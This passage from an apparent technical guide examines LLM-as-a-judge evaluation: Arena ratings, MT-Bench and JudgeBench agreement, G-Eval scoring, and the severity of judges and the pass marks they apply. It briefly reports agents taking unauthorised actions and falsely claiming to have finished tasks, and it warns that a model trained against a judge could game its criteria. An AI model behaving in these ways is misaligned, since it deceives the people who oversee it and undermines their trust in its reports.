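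Agreement with human votes cannot reveal a bias that the voters share. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4, and probably people, prefer. The higher MT-Bench score did not mean that the model knew much more, though some of the gain may reflect real improvement in following instructions, which MMLU hardly measures.

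### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has grown from a research project into a company. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena still ranks text models by users' votes.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. It finds the model scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. The leaderboard then converts these scores to an Elo-style scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and adds an arbitrary constant, which doesn't change the differences between scores.

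The level of a rating means little, as standings from mid-November 2026 show. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1526 points and fourth for front-end web development with 1768. The model has a higher rating where it ranks lower because each leaderboard has its own votes and scale. Neither rating measures how many of the model's answers users would accept.

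Arena also tries to separate what a model says from how it presents it. With one feature of style, such as length, the extended model is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j + β(s_i − s_j))))

where s_i and s_j measure the feature in the two answers and β is how strongly voters respond to it. The fit estimates β together with the qualities, so q_i describes how model i would do against answers of the same style. This adjustment can go too far if longer answers are also more complete, because it may then remove some real quality. It also corrects only for the features in the formula.

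In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search while it studied these effects.

Answer position also affects human voters. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes, Arena found a bias towards the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. It added a term for each to the formula and began counting the votes in May. Users who do not want to choose can skip, and Arena discards those comparisons, so this growing share of the data contains only votes for a winner and cannot be used to tell when both answers were bad.

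Ratings also depend on which prompts users enter and which models are paired. To keep popular prompts from dominating the results, Arena limits the number of votes it keeps on the most common ones, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also gives less weight to pairings that occur often. But users still choose the prompts. Arena classed about a third of them as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level in November 2025, so an overall rating mostly reflects everyday requests. Arena's separate leaderboard for medicine and healthcare is closer to what a health developer needs, though the voters are still the people who asked the questions rather than clinicians.

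Developers can influence which models appear as well. Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, let them test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and see the results. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, the highest score will probably be too high by luck. Arena marks the score of a model first tested this way as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. Those later votes should correct for luck, but they do not correct for choosing the version whose style best suits Arena's voters.

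Arena has begun to measure more than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. The leaderboard draws on behaviour such as retries and users' expressions of disapproval. In October Arena added an index of failures, including unauthorised actions and false reports of having finished a task. Unlike a rating, a failure rate has a meaningful zero, but it depends on recognising failures correctly. Arena found that its simple rules for detecting failed computer commands flagged some correct tests and missed some errors. It replaced the rules with an LLM judge and changed the scoring formula at the same time, and many models' scores changed.

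### Newer judges, preferences and correctness

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison with human votes on a much larger scale in March and April 2026. Their 21 judges from nine providers made about 541,000 judgements on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, the judges agreed with humans 79% to 85% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4 three years earlier. Cohen's kappa was 0.38 to 0.51, which is 33 to 41 percentage points lower than the agreement rates.

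Much of this gap arises because the kappa figures include ties, while the agreement figures exclude them. If the three verdicts were equally common, GPT-4's 2023 figure of 66% agreement with ties included would give a kappa of about 0.49, well within the range of the new judges.

The human labellers agreed with each other 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. The median judge scored 0.44, so these kappas don't indicate that the judges are worse than people. Better judges may not be able to score much higher on MT-Bench, because the people who supplied the votes disagreed so often.

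JudgeBench provides a more informative comparison. It has 350 pairs of answers, each labelled for which answer is objectively correct. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the label, excluding ties.

| Judge | MT-Bench (human preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
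| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |

All five judges agree with human preferences at similar rates, but on correctness two are nearly always right and two are only slightly better than chance. Norman and colleagues report 14 places as the largest change in a judge's rank between benchmarks, but in their detailed ranking by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The judges score so close together on MT-Bench that small differences can change their ranks, but an 18-point drop in agreement is not an artefact of ranking.

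The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning to keep the conditions comparable, so some judges might do better on JudgeBench in normal use. JudgeBench also tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair, so it does not measure how often the judge would pass a wrong answer shown alone. The validation procedure that Norman and colleagues recommend does not measure this either. It calls for kappa, reversed answer orders, repeated runs and at least two contrasting benchmarks, but a judge could meet all of these requirements without anyone having checked a pass mark.

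### How far the evidence supports rankings

The evidence for ranking is stronger than the raw agreement figures suggest. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models of very different strength. The 85% figure is an average over all the pairs they included, many of which were easy to judge because the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Each model's average win rate according to LLM judges also closely matched its win rate according to humans.

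Brocai and Becker explain why mistakes on close pairs do so little damage. If two items differ in quality by Δ on the Bradley–Terry scale, then

log P(better one wins) − log P(worse one wins) = Δ

so reversing a verdict changes the evidence for a ranking by exactly the size of the gap. Measures of agreement and consistency count every pair equally, and close pairs account for most of the errors.

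They tested the effect on rankings by simulating judges that all matched human choices 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The rankings became much worse as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones. They then compared six real judges on two sets of school texts, giving 12 results. Consistency on the most distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. For example, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini kept their choices about equally often on one set of texts (78% and 80%), but their rankings correlated with the teachers' at 0.69 and 0.83.

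Twelve results can reveal only strong relationships, and school texts differ from chatbot answers. Brocai and Becker chose school texts because each had its own human rating, which chatbot benchmarks usually lack. They also cite earlier work showing that a consistent bias can preserve a judge's ranking while distorting its absolute scores, so their defence of judges applies only to ranking.

It is weakest when models have similar scores. In the November 2026 standings reported by IT之家, the top ten text models were within 29 points of each other, so the first would beat the tenth only about 54% of the time. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model to show this uncertainty. A judge's random errors would average out over enough comparisons, but a consistent preference for the length or layout of one model's answers would not, and it could decide the order of models this close.

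Suppose an LLM judge picks the health developer's new chatbot over the old one in 75% of comparisons, with the answers shown in both orders. If the judge's choices have matched people's on similar questions, this result is good evidence that users would also prefer the new chatbot. If the new chatbot wins only 52% of comparisons, the judge's slight bias toward longer answers could explain the whole difference.

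## Correlation with human ratings: G-Eval

Zheng and colleagues turned their judge's scores into choices before comparing them with human votes. Also in 2023, Liu and colleagues compared a judge's scores directly with human ratings of the same texts. Their method, G-Eval, is the best-known way to get an absolute score from a language model, and software for testing chatbots still includes it. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many later studies use the same design, in which people and a judge rate each text and the researchers report the correlation.

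### From a criterion to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to score the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. G-Eval has four steps.

1. The researcher describes the task and defines the criterion. The definition of coherence asks for a well-organised summary that builds from sentence to sentence.
2. The judge model writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence there were three: find the article's key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and choose a score.
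3. The researcher puts all of this into a prompt with the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank for the score. The model fills in the blank.
4. Instead of using the number the model wrote, G-Eval averages all the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model was to write each one.

The formula for the last step is

score = Σ p(s_i) × s_i

where s_i is a possible score and p(s_i) is its probability. Take two summaries for which the model's probabilities are as follows.

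| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.40 |
| Summary B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.75 |

For summary A, the sum is 0.10 + 1.65 + 1.40 + 0.25 = 3.40. GPT-4's probabilities for each score were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each text.

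Liu and colleagues added the weighting to reduce ties, which arose because one number, such as 3, often dominated the scores and because models usually gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. Weighting raised the average rank correlation (Spearman's rho) with human ratings of summaries from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau fell for GPT-4, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the way tau treats tied pairs, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement.

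Weighting each score by its probability lets G-Eval rank texts more finely, but it doesn't link any score to an acceptable level of quality. It can also change which texts pass. If the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the most likely score is 4 but the weighted score is 3.8, so the text would meet a pass mark of 4 only without the weighting. A weighted score of 3 can come from a probability near 1 for a score of 3, or from equal probabilities for 1 and 5.

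Safety researchers use the same formula. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scores how well answers align with human values, from 0 to 100. If it assigns a 60% probability to a score of 30 and a 40% probability to a score of 40, the answer's final score is 34.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

The main test used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the human score for each quality is the average of their ratings (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026). Liu and colleagues also used Topical-Chat, which has ratings of dialogue replies, and QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation, was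 the strongest earlier method on SummEval.

| | G-Eval with GPT-4 | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.575 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.507 | 0.386 | 0.446 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.455 | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.547 | 0.385 | 0.426 |
| SummEval: published average | 0.514 | 0.401 | 0.474 |
| Topical-Chat: average | 0.588 | 0.585 | 0.417 |
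| QAGS: average | 0.611 | 0.461 | 0.575 |

(The four SummEval figures for GPT-4 actually average 0.523, slightly more than the published 0.514.)

These were good results for 2023. ROUGE-1, a standard measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, averaged only 0.192 on SummEval. G-Eval's correlation also fell less than BARTScore's when summaries reworded their sources. The two methods matched on one half of QAGS, but on the half with the most rewording, G-Eval using GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.537, compared with 0.159 for BARTScore. The model-written evaluation steps raised G-Eval's correlation slightly, mostly on fluency, where it was 0.403 without them.

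### Errors that a correlation of 0.5 allows

Correlation does not measure a judge's overall leniency, but suppose a developer corrects for it by setting the pass mark so that the judge fails 100 of 1,000 health answers, the same number clinicians would reject. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a Spearman correlation of 0.514, the judge fails about 34 of the 100 unacceptable answers. It passes the other 66 and fails 66 acceptable ones. A higher pass mark would catch more unacceptable answers but also fail more acceptable ones.

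*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured both correlation with human ratings and agreement on which summaries passed. Sixteen small models scored the SummEval summaries, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass for both judges and humans. The table shows five of the judges, with results averaged over the four qualities.

| Judge | Spearman correlation | Raw agreement at a pass mark of 4 | Cohen's kappa |
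|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.520 | 74% | 0.399 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 70% | 0.217 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.324 | 64% | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.322 | 44% | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 69% | 0.065 |

Phi-4's correlation with human ratings is almost the same as that of G-Eval using GPT-4, but it put about a quarter of the summaries on the wrong side of the pass mark. The next three judges rank the summaries about equally well, but their agreement with humans at the pass mark ranges from 44% to 70%. Qwen2.5-1.5B barely ranks them at all but still reaches 69% agreement, which is little better than chance according to its kappa. For coherence alone, Phi-4-mini had a correlation of 0.405 and a kappa of 0.019. Laddha and colleagues chose the pass mark of 4 themselves, so even the best of these figures does not show that a judge can recognise an acceptable summary.

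### Higher scores for machine-written summaries

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the level of G-Eval's scores when they compared human-written summaries with GPT-3.5's. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had paid freelance writers to summarise news articles in about 50 words for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. Six annotators then compared 100 of these summaries with GPT-3.5's summaries of the same articles, and they could judge a pair equally good.

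Liu and colleagues divided the pairs into those where people preferred the human summary, those where they preferred GPT-3.5's, and ties, then averaged GPT-4's scores for each kind of summary in each group. The human summaries scored higher when people preferred them than when they didn't, so the scores partly followed people's preferences. But GPT-3.5's summaries had the higher average in all three groups, even where people preferred the human ones. In that group, a pass mark between the two averages would pass a typical GPT-3.5 summary and fail a typical human one.

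Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, and even the annotators hardly agreed on which was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement). The second is that a model may apply the same criteria when it judges as when it writes, and so rate text like its own more highly. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are different models, but Liu and colleagues expected them to write in similar ways.

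The annotators' low agreement explains why G-Eval failed to match their choices pair by pair, but not why its scores favoured GPT-3.5 in every group, since the annotators as a whole split evenly. Crowdworkers who rated summaries from 1 to 5 in separate rounds also saw little difference. Zhang and colleagues report coherence scores of 4.39 for the writers and 4.26 for GPT-3.5, and relevance scores of 4.26 for the writers and 4.40 for GPT-3.5. A bias towards machine-written text is therefore the more likely cause of the gap, although Liu and colleagues call their experiment preliminary.

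Nobody in either study judged which summaries were good enough, so this was still a comparison. It does show that scores shift depending on who wrote the text, and moving a single pass mark cannot correct that. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model trained to raise its G-Eval score could learn to meet the judge's criteria instead of the task's requirements.

### What a 4 for coherence means

G-Eval's criteria are generic. The researcher defines a criterion such as coherence once, the model writes one set of evaluation steps for it, and the judge applies both to every summary of every article.

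A 4 for coherence means that the judge rated the summary's structure and flow one point below the top of its scale. The summary is probably better organised than one the same judge gave a 2. But the definition doesn't describe what a 4 looks like or which faults lower the score, and the model's own steps add only that 1 is the lowest score and 5 the highest. A 4 also doesn't mean that the facts are right, which the separate consistency score covers, or that a reader could rely on the summary. A human 4 is ambiguous too, because it may be the average of three 4s or of a 3, a 4 and a 5.

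In the fever example, answer B could deserve a 5 for coherence without mentioning urgent care. G-Eval's steps include checking a summary for key points, but the judge can find those in the source article. A health question comes with no such source, so the judge would have to infer that the baby's age makes urgent care essential.

Some prompts describe each level of the scale, as G-Eval's prompt for engagingness does from 1 (generic and dull) to 3 (very interesting). Others label only the ends, like the SummEval prompt in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), where 1 is very poor and 5 is excellent. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, name an acceptable level on their scale from 1 to 10, where 5 and 6 are "acceptable" and 7 and 8 are "good". Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave one summary a 6, but gave it a 5 when told to give more weight to coverage of the article and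 a 7 when told to give coverage less weight. They checked the scores only against experts' rankings of summaries of the same article, so they did not test whether experts would find a summary that scored 5 acceptable.

Software makes it easy to apply an untested pass mark. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, offers a check based on G-Eval in which users write their own criteria, and the default pass mark is 0.7 for all of them. Opik, a similar tool, has a model score answers from 0 to 10 using G-Eval's steps and weighting, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues never tested a pass mark for G-Eval, so their results don't support choosing 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.8.

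### Scoring judges in 2026

Newer models rank texts better. In October 2026, Yamamoto and Kuroki ran G-Eval with GPT-5.6 Sol and found a Spearman correlation of 0.721 on SummEval and 0.587 on a set of short stories. The 0.721 is not directly comparable with 0.514, because they averaged the scores for the four qualities before calculating the correlation. Asking the same model for a single overall score gave 0.693 on summaries and 0.462 on stories, so G-Eval's separate criteria helped mainly with stories. Under the same assumptions as in the example of 1,000 health answers, a judge with a correlation of 0.72 would still pass about half of the 100 unacceptable answers.

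*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported correlations between LLM judges and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Correlations were among the lowest for open-ended counselling and near the highest for scoring clinical skills. A health chatbot's conversations may be more like counselling than like the scoring of clinical skills.

A correlation can also be higher because researchers averaged the scores first. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings with people's on traits such as guardedness and deference. For single responses, correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait. They were much higher for each model's average scores, because errors on individual responses partly cancelled out. But a developer who wants to block unacceptable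 answers needs each answer's score to be accurate.

The choice of scale matters too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 graduate students score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement using the intraclass correlation, which falls if one side scores consistently higher. On SummEval, ordinary correlation was fairly high, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.58 on the 0–5 scale and 0.46 on the 0–10 scale. The difference between scales is uncertain because there were only 25 summaries, and on MT-Bench agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale. Individual judges' scores also varied with the scale. Mistral-7B's scores for the same summaries on the three scales, converted to a common range, had an intraclass correlation of only 0.60, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer therefore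 can't assume that a pass mark of 3 out of 5 equals 6 out of 10.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* credits G-Eval with repeatable scores but warns of arbitrariness and bias. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) shows that scores can be repeatable without being reliable. In the study, two models run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

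| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score relative to humans | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

LLaMA repeated its own scores more often than Qwen did, but its scores were further from the human ones. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. LLaMA's scores were on average more than 20 points too high, even though the prompt described what each 20-point band meant.

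Tiwari tested only two small, older judges on answers from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so stronger judges may do much better on typical chatbot answers. The results also varied by subject. The correlation between LLaMA's scores and human ratings was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on maths. Raising LLaMA's pass mark by 23 points would offset its average leniency, but its scores for maths answers would still be almost unrelated to human ratings.

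## Tests of judges at a pass mark

Tiwari's two small judges scored answers far too high. Newer judges make errors of level almost as large, usually in the other direction.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 school essays and compared the level of their scores with people's. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which gives each essay up to 1,000 points, 200 for each of five skills. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a 2012 automated marking competition, and two trained raters had marked each one. Every judge marked each essay three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the scores, but added the tests of a pass mark, calibration and monitoring later, so those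 results are exploratory.

### Similar correlations, 219 points apart

On the Brazilian essays, all 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. That 219-point spread is about 44 points for each of the five skills, more than one 40-point scoring step. The table shows six of the judges.

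| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average score relative to humans | Typical error | Typical error without severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

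The typical error is the root mean square of the differences between the judge's scores and the human ones. It has two parts:

(typical error)² = (average difference)² + (spread of the differences around their average)²

For Nova Lite, 216² is roughly 148² + 157². Adding 148 points to all of its scores would remove the 148² and leave the 157². The last column applies this calculation to Sunkavalli's figures and almost reverses the order of the judges. Sonnet 4.6 goes from the largest error of all 12 to the smallest once its severity is removed. Most of the remaining errors are similar in size, and noise in the human scores contributes to all of them.

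Trained people differ much less in severity than LLM judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations. Averaged over the four sets of English essays, every judge scored lower than the human raters, by 12% to 31% of the range.

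Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes which judge looks best. He ranked judges by weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, before and after correcting each judge's severity. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029, and chance could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test could not have detected smaller effects. The results give no evidence that severity misleads a developer who chooses judges by their agreement with people.

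### A pass mark of 600

To see how severity affects verdicts, Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays and examined Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. The percentages below are shares of all essays, not false pass or false fail rates.

| Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600 | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Misclassified | Error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 56% | 1% | 57% | 55 points too low |
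| Calibrated on 100 anchor essays | 10% | 16% | 26% | 6 points too high |

Sunkavalli measured the average gap between the judge's scores and human scores on 100 anchor essays, which people had already scored, then shifted the judge's other scores by that amount. This removed most of the wrong fails but added many wrong passes, and the judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

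The pass rate improved much more than the individual verdicts did, because wrong passes and wrong fails largely cancel out. A developer estimating the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable could start from the calibrated pass rate, and can correct it further statistically. But a judge used to block each unacceptable answer would still get a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

More anchors would not solve this. Across all the judges, shifting the scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them gave 154, too close to 160 to be a clear improvement. Matching scores by their position in each distribution, much as *Quantiles, Not Points* does, did worse, at 178, probably because 100 essays are too few to estimate two whole distributions.

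The human scores on the Brazilian essays are a weak reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the dataset has one set of scores per essay with no record of who gave them. The 56% figure depends on these scores, since stricter human markers would have passed fewer essays, but the 219-point spread is the same when measured from the judges' own average.

Sunkavalli ran a firmer check on one set of English essays, treating one trained rater's scores as correct and setting a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while uncalibrated LLM judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%. The judges had to return their scores without explaining them first, and they might do better if allowed to reason before scoring.

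### When one shift is not enough

A judge's severity can vary with the quality of the answer. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern doesn't reflect the judges' severity, because an essay with a very high human score was probably marked generously, and any second marker, human or model, will tend to score it lower.

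Sunkavalli removed the illusion for the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. Judges were still harsher on the better essays in two of the four sets. They showed no such pattern in the third set and were harsher on the worse essays in the fourth. A developer therefore has to check for the pattern on the answers being judged. If a health judge compresses its scores by being harsher on better answers, raising all the scores by the same amount will push some of the worst answers over the pass mark.

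Severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the same judges' severity on the same kind of essay changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric left the order of the judges from lenient to severe nearly unchanged in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). The same anchors can be reused after the prompt changes, but the judge has to score them again.

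### Disagreement about particular answers

A judge that is neither harsh nor lenient on average can still make many mistakes at a pass mark. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on German law exams, where federal rules set the lowest pass at 4 out of 18, equivalent to 50 of the 100 points in the study's rubric. Three reviewers marked each of 45 solutions without knowing whether a person, a person using AI or a model had written it. The average score from the main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. However, its scores on individual solutions were off by an average of 10.8 points, and its pass and fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers'. Correcting the judge's average would not reduce these errors, because that average was already almost exact.

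The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the reviewers' own. Nagl and colleagues also measured how close the judge and the five reviewers each came to the mark given by the expert who had set the task. The judge came at least as close as three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but was further off than all five on solutions written by models. The samples are small, but a judge of chatbot answers marks only machine-written text, so good results on human work may not carry over.

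Two judges with the same average absolute error can make different kinds of error. One might score every answer 1 point too high, while the other scores half the answers 1 point too high and half 1 point too low. Moving the pass mark corrects for only the first judge's errors.

This limits what a developer can learn from a study by RAND, a US research organisation, which measured that kind of average. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of prompting judges on student essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests. They used normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' as a fraction of the scale. Putting the experts' whole rubric into one prompt usually worked best. The errors with this method ranged from 0.04 to 0.26, depending on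 the task and the judge model. On the two tasks with a formal comparison, they were 9 to 25 percentage points lower than those of a smaller judge or an older one trained specially for evaluation.

On the student essays, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.134, or about two-thirds of a point on a scale from 1 to 6. A small group of people without expertise in marking had an error of 0.159. GPT-4.1 was therefore a good substitute for untrained markers, but an error of this size can put many essays with scores near a pass mark on the wrong side of it. Dev and colleagues did not set a pass mark. All their judge models are now old, and newer ones may have smaller errors.

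They also found that dividing a rubric into more criteria does not by itself improve the scores. When a model split the rubric for harmful requests into weighted criteria, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.10 to 0.24. For the biology questions, biologists had written lists of required items. Checking these items one at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.26 to 0.16 but did not help GPT-4.1, whose error was 0.12 when it read the whole list at once and 0.14 when it checked items separately.

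Scoring an answer several times doesn't help much either. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between repeated runs of the same judge made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, and averaging repeated scores reduces only that part. Differences in severity made up 16.7%, and disagreement between judges about particular essays made up 14.3%. One of the registered tests was whether any judge could come as close to the human scores as the trained raters came to each other. The best judge managed this on only one of the four sets of English essays.

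### Low scores that judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges' errors are too similar to cancel out when a developer averages several judges, as they would if severity varied at random from judge to judge. They collected seven sets of human ratings on ordered levels, covering learner essays, conversations, chatbot replies and answers to everyday questions. Three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) rated the same texts, as did two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation.

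On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For the three LLM judges and Jev, the average weighted kappa on learner essays was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human ratings. On chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. Noise in the human ratings could produce some of this gap, but the judges also made the same mistakes. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. The median of several judges' scores was never significantly more accurate than the most accurate single judge.

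The shared errors were mostly ratings that were too low. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three LLM judges rated texts lower on average than people did. The gap was widest on the learner essays, which were written by pupils learning English and rated from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Judge or rater | Exact match with the human level, learner essays |
|---|---|
| Jev | 13% or 15%, depending on the form of the question |
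| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 47% or 51%, depending on the form of the question |
| Trained raters, against each other | 51% |

Human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 36% of their ratings, while no LLM judge did so in more than 4.2%. Rounding exaggerates the difference, because nearly half of the human ratings were averages halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. This raised the human ratings by about a quarter of a level on average. That is too little to explain the gap on grammar, where the most severe LLM judge was almost two levels below the human raters.

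Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters knew conventions that the rubric leaves out. The grammar levels differ only in words such as "many" and "some", so a marker has to know how many errors are usual in a learner's essay. The raters were trained for this, but the judges had only the rubric, which describes level 5 as native-like. Both raters put one essay's grammar at level 2, but all three LLM judges put it at level 1, and Gemini cited errors in nearly every clause. The judges were most accurate on cohesion, where the levels name features that a reader can point to in the text.

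This explanation came after the results and has not been tested. The Decider's results also count against it. The Decider had the same rubric and no examples, yet it matched the human level about as often as the raters matched each other. Nothing in its published training data accounts for this agreement.

A shift that corrects severity on one kind of text can introduce errors on another. Two of the seven sets used the same wording to ask how engaging a reply was, but one contained casual conversations between people playing invented characters and the other contained conversations about set topics. Raising the Decider's scores by one level increased its exact matches on the casual conversations from 12% to at least 70%, but reduced them on the other set from 54% to 46%. A health developer might likewise need separate anchors for answers about fever and answers about medication.

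Some judges are lenient. *MA-Bench* had two lenient alternate judges, and *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports that one of its five judges, Gemma 4 31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on each of five qualities. The benchmark turns those scores into passes and fails, so Gemma's higher scores could raise pass rates. Comparing the judges with one another cannot show whether Gemma was too lenient or the others too severe, and given the results on learner essays, siding with the majority is a poor way to decide.

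### A boundary the rules left open

Sometimes the judges and the experts disagree because the marking rules do not define the threshold. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale of 0 to 10. All of them had the official marking rules and a model answer.

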